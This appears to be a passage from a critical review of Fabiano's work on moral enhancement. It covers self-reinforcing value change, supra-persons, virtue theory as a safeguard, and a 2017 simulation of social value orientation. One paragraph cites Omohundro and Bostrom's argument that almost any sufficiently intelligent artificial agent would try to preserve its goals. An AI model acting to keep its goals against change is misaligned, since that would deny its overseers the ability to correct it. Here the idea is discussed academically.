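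More altruism could also weaken co-operation inside a group. In *A Fundamental Problem with Moral Enhancement*, Fabiano notes that people punish cheats even when they aren't the victims and punishing leaves them worse off. People who care more about others may be less willing to hurt a cheat, which would make cheating more worthwhile. He adds that agreeable people seem more likely to obey unjust orders, as in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, and that obedience and parochialism together help totalitarian regimes to arise. The last step is speculative, but the point about punishment has some experimental support, since raised serotonin makes people less willing to punish unfairness. Fabiano later misreports one of the relevant experiments, saying that people with lowered serotonin rejected fewer unfair offers, when the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2008 that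 they rejected more.

### Steve's pills

A moral enhancement might also change what people want from the next one. Fabiano imagines a man, Steve, who thinks all violence is wrong but sometimes feels violent urges when he sees extreme injustice. Steve takes a pill to become less aggressive. He now hates violence more, and despises his occasional thought that something might justify it, so he takes another pill to get rid of the thought. Eventually he would sacrifice anything for peace. Life on Earth no longer seems worthwhile to him, because no number of happy lives could make up for the violence in it. He then willingly takes a pill that makes him favour human extinction, which he would never have done before the first enhancement.

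Fabiano explains this risk through higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. If a treatment makes people want to value peace more, it also makes the next dose more attractive, which he calls self-reinforcement. A whole population could take a drug to become slightly more utilitarian and then want to go further.

But this effect doesn't always lead to extremism. Let x be the strength of Steve's opposition to violence and T(x) the strength he would consider ideal, so that he takes another pill to reach T(x) whenever it is greater than x. Suppose T(x) = 2 + 0.5x and he starts at 1. He moves to 2.5, then 3.25, then 3.625, gradually approaching 4. If instead T(x) = x + 1, his opposition grows by 1 with every pill and never levels off. Every pill raises his ideal in both cases, but only the second leads to extremism. Fabiano gives a good reason to expect T to rise with x, but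 no reason to expect it to rise fast enough to make Steve an extremist.

Fabiano's description of Steve also has a problem. He says that aggressiveness is a trait and therefore a higher-order desire, which would mean that Steve wants to want violence. Yet Steve starts out wishing that he had no such urges. A pill that weakened the urges without changing his opinion of violence would give him what he wanted, and he would have no reason to take a second one. Fabiano thinks such a precise treatment is implausible, because a consistent pattern of behaviour with no higher-order desire behind it would be an odd coincidence. But a bad temper is such a pattern, and plenty of people have one and wish they didn't.

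Irreversibility is a more convincing danger because a single pill could cause it. Suppose Steve commits to stopping after one dose, then finds that world poverty no longer outrages him because moral outrage now feels too much like violence. He doesn't want to undo this change, although his earlier self would have. Fabiano uses "irreversible" to mean that people would be unwilling to go back, though somebody else might still force them to. Any mistake in the original treatment would then tend to last.

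Thomas Douglas replies to arguments of this kind that if a mild step is good, and people who have lived with its results want to go further, their experience is some evidence that going further is good too. Fabiano answers that this works only if the later people can judge at least as well as we can. A moral enhancement could change people's judgement, so Steve would want his tenth pill mostly because he had taken the first nine. Fabiano makes an exception for treatments that specifically improve people's ability to see moral truth. He also argues that we want to become better by our own standards, and that a strong present belief that an extreme is wrong can outweigh what later people think.

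This is a good answer to Douglas about Steve, but it can't justify always preferring present judgement. Fabiano himself thinks our morality is unfit for the modern world. A slave owner in 1800 could have used the same argument to dismiss the opinions of everyone who grew up after abolition. Whether later people should persuade us depends on how they came to disagree with us. Their opinions would be weaker evidence if a drug had changed their minds by bypassing their reasoning than if new experience or arguments had.

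### Whether evolution has made people robust

Allen Buchanan rejects the idea that a human being is like a house of cards, and in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) he gives three reasons to expect organisms to survive a bad change. They often have several features that do the same job (redundancy). They consist of fairly separate systems, so damage to one need not spread (modularity). Many small changes in genes or surroundings have no visible effect (canalization). For example, changing the last letter of a three-letter unit of genetic code often leaves the resulting protein unchanged.

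Fabiano replies that these protections evolved against recurring dangers, such as common mutations and diseases, and that our ancestors never faced drugs that redesigned their moral character. More than 99.9% of species have gone extinct despite their evolved robustness, often because their environment changed too drastically. He also thinks morality is much less modular than the rest of the body, because it relies on many connected brain areas.

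Fabiano's point about new dangers is sound but limited, because defences against old threats sometimes work against new ones, as when the liver breaks down a synthetic drug. The extinction figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers billions of years and extinctions that followed a change in climate tell us little about changes to an organism's own traits. Fabiano offers more relevant evidence when he says that antidepressants and drugs for attention disorders already have modest but measurable effects on moral traits. Millions of people have taken these drugs for decades without any obvious social disaster. The drugs aren't meant to change morality, and a deeper change could be far worse, but their record suggests that people can tolerate small changes in moral traits.

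### Beings with a higher moral status

In the thesis Fabiano also considers whether moral enhancement could be dangerous by going too far in the right direction. Most people think persons have a higher moral status than other animals because of their mental capacities. If moral enhancement greatly increased those capacities, it might produce supra-persons, whose lives and interests would matter more than ours. Agar fears that it would then often be morally right to sacrifice ordinary people for the benefit of supra-persons. Buchanan denies that such beings are possible, because he thinks everyone above the threshold of personhood has equal status. Douglas suggests that status could be equal across the normal human range and rise again above it.

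Fabiano doubts that supra-persons would treat us well just because they were morally superior. Humans understand cruelty better than any other animal, yet they farm and kill animals on an industrial scale. Our greater abilities have increased our power to do harm more than our restraint. Even perfectly moral supra-persons might conclude that the world would be better without us. Adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, Fabiano imagines peaceful aliens, wiser than us, who explain why the universe would be better off without humans and offer us a device that would end human life painlessly. He thinks most people would at least hesitate to use it, so they should also hesitate to create supra-persons and let them make that decision.

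Douglas replies that whatever relative status ordinary people lose, those who become supra-persons gain. Fabiano's answer depends on psychological continuity. He takes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan the idea that a person's present interest in a future benefit depends partly on how closely they are connected to whoever will receive it. If a dog became as intelligent as a human, the new creature might have a wonderful life, but the change might not have been in the dog's interest. Suppose John becomes a supra-person and Jim doesn't. If Jim's loss of relative status is g and John keeps a fraction c of his psychological connections, the combined effect on their present interests is

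c × g − g,

which is negative whenever c is less than 1. At c = 0.6 the net loss is 0.4g. John might gain enough in other ways, such as a longer or richer life, to make up for it, but the change in status alone no longer balances. *Moral Enhancement Can Kill* takes the concern about identity further. It argues that moral traits may constitute a person's identity, so changing them enough could end that person's existence.

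Fabiano thinks something would be lost even if supra-persons replaced humanity over a generation without harming any existing person. Everyone alive could agree to be sterilised and die naturally while slow-maturing supra-persons grew up to succeed them. He cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that people value the future partly because they belong to a chain that later generations will continue. Supra-persons might be too different to continue it. Fabiano also imagines aliens who can fill 10,000 years on a planet with either 100 separate, sterile generations or one population that reproduces throughout. Well-being at each moment is the same in both cases, but he thinks the continuous history is better.

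To explain why continuity might have objective value, Fabiano draws on work on artificial agents by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. They argue that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. This shows that continuity is useful to such agents, but not that it is good in itself. The argument better supports Fabiano's claim about irreversibility, since it explains why Steve would refuse to go back. But it also suggests that people would refuse the first pill if they understood that it would change their basic values.

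Fabiano thinks similar concerns about continuity could apply to other technologies. In a blog post on effort and psychological continuity, he mentions superintelligence and whole-brain emulation, the copying of a human mind onto a computer. In his thesis, he says that general AI is more likely than enhancement to suddenly produce agents far more efficient than we are, but he leaves general AI aside.

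None of this applies to modest treatments. People already differ a great deal in empathy and co-operativeness, and nobody concludes that the kindest have a higher moral status, so a moderate rise in concern for outsiders would hardly create supra-persons. Fabiano prefers to spread larger changes over so many generations that the total difference is no greater than we would expect without enhancement. That would protect continuity, but it is far too slow to address the dangers that worry Persson and Savulescu. It might not prevent what happened to Steve either, since a society could also reach an extreme through many small changes, each of which its members welcomed.

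## Virtue theory as a safeguard

To avoid these dangers, Fabiano wants people to choose moral enhancements using a virtue theory, an account of which human traits lead to good. He follows the philosopher Julia Driver in separating this from virtue ethics, which claims that all of morality rests on the virtues. He needs only the descriptive theory, so even a utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, could accept his proposal. The proposal fills the last chapter of the thesis, and Fabiano kept the same requirements and favoured framework in his 2021 article.

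### Five requirements

Fabiano traces the risks to three kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows which moral theory is correct, so nobody knows exactly what an ideal person would be like. Psychologists only partly understand the moral traits people have now. And nobody can predict how those traits, or the societies that depend on them, would respond to a deep change. He thinks a safe guide to moral enhancement must therefore meet five requirements:

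- It is robust to moral uncertainty, so following it won't lead to disaster if the moral theory behind it is wrong or incomplete.
- It fits the evidence on moral psychology and deals with traits that technology could plausibly change.
- It balances traits against one another.
- It preserves identity, which for Fabiano mainly means psychological continuity.
- It takes account of effects on society as well as on the person treated.

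The idea of balance comes from Aristotle, who thought that courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. Fabiano adds that the right amount of one trait depends on the others. Slightly too much courage may do little harm in someone with little ambition, but a lot of harm in someone with too much ambition. The social requirement concerns context. In a post for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Fabiano says that virtue enhancement would increase altruism while keeping people willing to punish cheats.

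### Jim's pill

Fabiano imagines a man named Jim who is about to take a pill that will make him more likely to choose whatever produces the largest total benefit for everyone. On a simple utilitarian view, Jim should take as much as he needs to become more co-operative. Someone using a virtue theory would first ask how the pill affects his other traits, since he might become more parochial or less willing to punish cheats. Jim also has a strong sense of justice, and a large dose could lead him to accept very unequal outcomes as long as the total was high. Fabiano accepts that Jim may give up some of his concern for equality if he understands the choice and cares more about the total, since this could bring his later self closer to his present values.

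The utilitarian in this example is careless, because utilitarians judge an act by all its consequences and would count a higher risk of war against the pill from the start. Fabiano concedes that utilitarians could consider such effects but says they would do so as an afterthought, while anyone thinking about virtues would expect the effects. This is plausible as a claim about habits, since people who try to maximise one quantity often overlook everything else. But it only shows that a utilitarian should use a checklist of traits.

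A virtue theory also needs some idea of the good to determine which traits lead to it. Fabiano accepts this for difficult cases and would otherwise start from well-researched traits that seem intuitively desirable. But co-operativeness is such a trait, and it is his main example of how a desirable trait can mislead us.

### Withholding a verdict

Critics of virtue ethics say it often gives no clear answer when virtues conflict. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse suggests asking what a virtuous person would do, but we may not know that even with perfect information. Fabiano thinks this may be a fault in a moral theory but is an advantage in a safety guide. Utilitarianism ranks every option even if it leaves out something important, so people who rely on it could confidently change themselves in the wrong direction. People using an incomplete virtue theory are more likely to find they have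 no answer and think again. That is valuable when a mistake could reinforce itself and leave nobody willing to undo it.

Stopping to think again is safe only if waiting is safe. A doctor who is unsure about a drug should keep it from a healthy volunteer but might be wrong to keep it from a dying patient, and Persson and Savulescu think humanity is closer to the dying patient. The lack of a verdict also doesn't guarantee a pause, since a government that wants to use a drug may take the absence of a clear objection as permission. People can also be cautious without virtue theory. For example, a utilitarian who isn't certain of utilitarianism can refuse any change that another plausible theory counts as a disaster.

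### Virtue and identity

Fabiano argues that people can usually become more virtuous without losing their identity. As evidence, he cites experiments by George Newman, Julian De Freitas and Joshua Knobe, who found that people tend to attribute good behaviour to someone's "true self" and to see bad behaviour as inauthentic. In another study, participants thought that addiction to a drug changed a person's identity less if the drug made the person morally better than if it made them worse. Fabiano also appeals to Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that acting well requires a unified self, and Alasdair MacIntyre, who thinks of a person's identity as a story about trying to live a good life.

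The experiments show only what people think about identity, and people may call a change authentic just because they approve of it. Psychological continuity depends on memories, intentions and values, and a welcome change can break those links as easily as an unwelcome one. Fabiano also cites a study by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, who concluded that morality is the most central part of identity. If so, moral traits are the least safe to alter. Fabiano's own counterexample is a drug that gives an extreme psychopath a working moral sense, which would make him more virtuous but might leave little of his former self. Fabiano would probably allow the drug, because he wants people to notice losses of identity without always putting identity first.

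*Identity, Virtue Theory, and the Death of Moral Enhancement* (Battisti and Bina, 2021) and *Moral Enhancement Frameworks and Narrative Identity* (Alonso, 2021), two commentaries on the article, also discuss identity. A third commentary, Jon Rueda's *Enhancing Virtue without Becoming Ned Flanders?*, refers in its title to the relentlessly nice neighbour in *The Simpsons*. According to FiloLab, Rueda's research group in Granada, it criticises Fabiano's article and concerns the long-term effects of focusing on traits such as altruism.

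Aristotle thought people become brave by doing brave things, which creates a further difficulty. Someone who has practised courage for 20 years can trace it to their own choices, which is harder for someone who got it from a drug. Fabiano can answer that he never expected a drug to be enough. He suggests that a timid person might need antidepressants, hormones, drugs for anxiety, drugs that act on dopamine, and time in a moderately risky place where courage pays off, all "in the right order and in the right amount".

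### Whether stable traits exist

Situationists think that behaviour depends much more on circumstances than on character. Whether people are honest today seems to depend more on their situation than on whether they were honest before, so there may be no such trait as honesty. If virtues don't exist, a theory of them is a poor guide to moral enhancement. Fabiano cites a 1972 paper by Alice Isen and Paula Levin for the claim about honesty, although their experiments were about helpfulness. In one, people who had just found a coin in a phone box were far more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers.

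Fabiano first replies that the brain handles morality in a way that resembles virtue theory more than its rivals. William Casebeer and Patricia Churchland reviewed the neuroscience and concluded that moral thinking uses many brain areas, and that good conduct depends on noticing what matters in a situation and having the right emotional response. Fabiano says that if people mainly calculated total welfare or followed rules, we would expect one specialised area to handle moral thinking. This inference is weak, because chess is largely calculation and still uses many parts of the brain. The evidence also fits the view of the situationists, who agree that people respond to cues in their surroundings.

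His second and better reply is that psychologists have found some stable traits, the big five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People's scores change little over the years, agree with ratings by friends and family, and are associated with outcomes such as career success. The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected that the big five may only reflect how we talk about one another. Fabiano thinks the link with life outcomes makes this unlikely, but he accepts that relying on self-reports is a weakness. However, an extravert is no better a person than an introvert, so these traits don't show that virtues exist.

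The objection threatens deep moral enhancement as well as virtue theory. If people have no stable traits, there are none to enhance, and reformers should change people's circumstances instead.

### Five candidate frameworks

Fabiano compares five ways of describing moral traits. He rates each from −1 to 2 on seven criteria. Six come from his five requirements, because he splits the one about evidence in two, and the seventh is whether the traits correspond to virtues. Four criteria count double because he thinks failing them could lead directly to catastrophe, so the highest possible score is 22.

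| Framework | What it describes | Main gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation | The weight people give to their own and others' benefit | No account of which weights are good | 13 |
| Moral development | Stages of moral reasoning from childhood onwards | No clear way to balance traits | 9 |
| Snow's account | Mental states that work together towards good social goals | Little research on their biology | 5 |
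| Character strengths | Six widely accepted virtues, such as justice and courage | Little evidence on how they interact | 4 |
| Big five | Five broad personality traits | No clear link to virtue | 1 |

The bioethicist James Hughes argued in 2015 that moral enhancement should target several virtues together, and proposed character strengths as the guide. Fabiano agrees with the aim but objects that psychologists designed both the big five and character strengths to minimize overlap between traits, so neither tells us much about balance. He also complains that Hughes devotes much of the paper to the benefits of niceness, which Fabiano associates with obedience to unjust orders. This is a little unfair, since Hughes does say that intelligence and self-control can make up for the wrong amount of niceness.

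The philosopher Nancy Snow answers the situationists by defining virtues as groups of beliefs, desires and feelings that produce consistent behaviour across situations the person sees as similar, even if an observer does not. For example, a man who never shoplifts but pads his expenses may seem inconsistent to a psychologist, though he sees only shoplifting as theft. The moral development option relies instead on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Most adults reach only the fourth or fifth. Fabiano suggests that drugs might reproduce natural maturing and take people a little further, with little danger to their identity. His table gives this option 9 points, but he rates its social effects lower in the accompanying text, which would make the total 7.

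A bigger problem with the scoring is that Fabiano gives the big five, character strengths and social value orientation full marks for robustness because they don't rely on a moral theory. By that standard, any measure unrelated to morality would also get full marks. People who use a framework that takes no position on what is good can still be wrong about what is good. Without the robustness criterion, social value orientation and moral development tie at 9 on the table's figures. Adding up the scores also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, so social value orientation comes first despite getting no points for preserving identity. Yet Fabiano says that failures in different areas lead to different catastrophes.

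### Social value orientation

Social value orientation measures how much people care about their own benefit and about other people's. We can express it as an angle θ and calculate the value U that someone places on an outcome:

U = cos(θ) × own benefit + sin(θ) × other's benefit.

An individualist has an angle of 0° and ignores the other person. A pro-social person has an angle of 45° and gives both people's benefits equal weight, while an altruist, at 90°, cares only about the other person. Weights can also be negative. A competitive person, at −45°, wants to gain while the other loses, and a sadomasochist, at 225°, wants both to lose. Most people in experiments fall between individualist and pro-social.

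Suppose Jim can choose between (8, 2), which gives him 8 and a stranger 2, and (6, 6). At 0° he values them at 8 and 6, so he takes (8, 2). At 45° both weights are about 0.71, so he values them at about 7.1 and 8.5 and takes (6, 6). His choice switches at about 27°, where tan(θ) = 0.5. A pill that moved him from 30° to 45° would change his character more than one that moved him from 20° to 30°, but only the second pill would change his choice.

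Fabiano likes this framework because it puts different preferences on one scale, predicts real choices and has a partly understood biological basis. Higher testosterone, for example, can make people more individualistic. He admits that it doesn't show which angle is best, and that it needs another dimension for group membership, since people may treat insiders and outsiders differently.

The basic formula also leaves out Jim's sense of justice. At 45° he is indifferent between (5, 5) and (10, 0), because both add up to 10. No angle makes him prefer (5, 5) to both (10, 0) and (0, 10), since the first preference requires more weight on the other person and the second requires more weight on himself. Researchers can add a separate term for equality, but without one, the framework Fabiano rates highest leaves out justice, as does the utilitarian guide he warns Jim about.

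### The 2017 simulation

In *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement* (2017), Anders Sandberg and Fabiano, who worked together at Oxford, simulated a society in which people can choose their own orientations. Their standard simulation has 100 agents and runs for 5,000 rounds. In each round, every agent plays ten two-person games against random partners. Each player has two options, and the payoffs are usually random. The agents know each other's preferences and choose their moves by calculating an equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

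The model keeps two scores for each agent. Vitality is the total benefit the agent has received, and satisfaction is how much the agent likes the results given its orientation, so an altruist can be satisfied and poor. After each round, agents compare themselves with others and move part of the way towards the orientation of someone more successful:

new weights = (1 − r) × old weights + r × the other agent's weights.

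Here r is the rate of imitation. Each agent also has a 1% chance of switching to a random orientation. In some versions, agents with very low vitality leave, and either a typical human or a copy of another agent replaces them. Sandberg and Fabiano call the cut-off a poverty threshold and usually set it at the bottom 5%.

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Random games, nobody removed | The population becomes either pro-social or sadomasochistic |
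| Random games, threshold near 1% | A fluctuating mixture of pro-social and sadistic agents |
| Random games, threshold of 5% or more | A population that is pro-social on average |
| Only individualist and pro-social changes available | Pro-social, even with a very small threshold |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Swings between widespread co-operation and widespread cheating |

If no agents are removed, a sadomasochistic society can last because its members all want the same thing. Two agents who both want to lose can easily arrange it, and since both are satisfied, others imitate them. Removing poor agents almost always ends such a society. Bringing in copies of existing agents instead of normal humans has much the same effect. Changing how agents choose whom to imitate also makes little difference.

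Summarising these results in the thesis, Fabiano first says that when low scorers leave, the agents all tend to become pro-social. He then says that a wholly co-operative population seems unstable and shifts to a mix of pro-social and individualistic agents. The paper supports the first claim for random games with a threshold of at least 5%, and for smaller thresholds if people can change only how individualistic or pro-social they are. The claim applies to the average, which stays close to that of normal humans, while individual agents vary around it. The paper doesn't report a stable mix of two separate groups under any conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, individualists can exploit a pro-social population, but this leads to a series of swings. The second claim is therefore accurate only if it means that the average agent combines concern for others with some self-interest.

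The model's outcome depends heavily on the threshold. Sandberg and Fabiano think the realistic figure is below 5%, and quite possibly below 1%, because few people in developed countries die of poverty. At that level, the model has no single stable outcome unless individualist and pro-social changes are the only ones available. This is much less reassuring than the claim that a pro-social population is stable, and it suggests that a government worried about the effects of moral enhancement should pay close attention to which drugs people can buy.

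Some people have proposed using drugs to abolish extreme suffering. Fabiano draws on the threshold again to warn that this could undermine co-operation by removing a penalty for very low payoffs. But the model removes agents for having low vitality, however satisfied they are, so a drug that made poor people feel better without making them richer would leave that penalty in place.

Sandberg and Fabiano also consider a single agent who thinks ahead and judges each possible orientation by the values the agent holds now. In random games against typical humans, an individualist does better by becoming more pro-social, because joint decisions then bring it more benefit. An altruist does better by giving its own benefit some weight. A pro-social agent has no reason to change. These results assume that everyone else's orientation stays the same.

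The model leaves out memory, reputation, special occupations such as policing, conflict between groups, and the punishment of cheats after a game. It therefore can't test Fabiano's main warnings, which concern parochialism and the punishment of cheats. Sandberg and Fabiano say that both could produce paradoxical effects. Games between two people are also a poor model of climate negotiations, in which each country can hope that the others will do the work.

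In the simulation, very uniform populations can co-operate well, but a few uncooperative outsiders can easily take them over because nobody inside resists. Fabiano's requirement of balance mostly concerns the traits of one person. If this result is correct, a treatment that gave everyone the same well-balanced character could still be dangerous.

### Safety against speed

Finding the right treatment could take a very long time. If the five parts of Fabiano's recipe for courage each came in three strengths and could be given in any order, there would be 5! × 3⁵ = 29,160 possible programmes for that one virtue. Researchers could rule out most of them without a trial, but they would still have to check how courage affected other traits, and then how the changed people affected society. This work makes Sparrow's worry about timing harder to answer.

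How much delay is reasonable depends on what it achieves. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.5% a year and a treatment would halve it. Waiting ten years to use the treatment lowers the chance of survival by about 2.4 percentage points. If tests during those ten years cut the treatment's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 2%, the delay is well worth it. Another 40 years of tests that cut that chance from 2% to 1% would not be, because the added delay would lower the chance of survival by almost 9 points in exchange for a gain of one. Fabiano gives no rule for when to stop testing, and virtue theory is unlikely to provide one, since its great advantage as a guide is that it often gives no verdict.

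Such a guide may also most clearly support the treatments that help least, because a small change to one trait raises few conflicts between virtues. A change large enough to affect relations between countries would alter many traits and create many conflicts, so the guide would be most likely to fail to settle whether to use the treatments that Fabiano considers necessary.

The guide could be too permissive when other people use it. Fabiano ends the chapter with some tentative applications, a few of them surprisingly bold. He notes that rich countries have more individualism and trust than poor ones, and suggests that raising both in developing countries would speed up modernisation. For rich countries with slow growth, he considers reversing a decline in sex hormones to make people save less and explore more. Both ideas would change whole populations for economic reasons, based on correlations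 that may have nothing to do with what causes growth. If a supporter of the guide can use it to reach these suggestions, it does little to restrain a government that already wants to enhance its citizens.

Fabiano wants researchers to keep looking for new risks and to revise the guide whenever they find one. This would work best with small trials in which untreated people decided whether anyone should have another dose, since someone like Steve can't be trusted to judge for himself. But small trials can't show how countries would treat one another after most of their citizens had taken the drug, and by then those citizens might not want to undo its effects.
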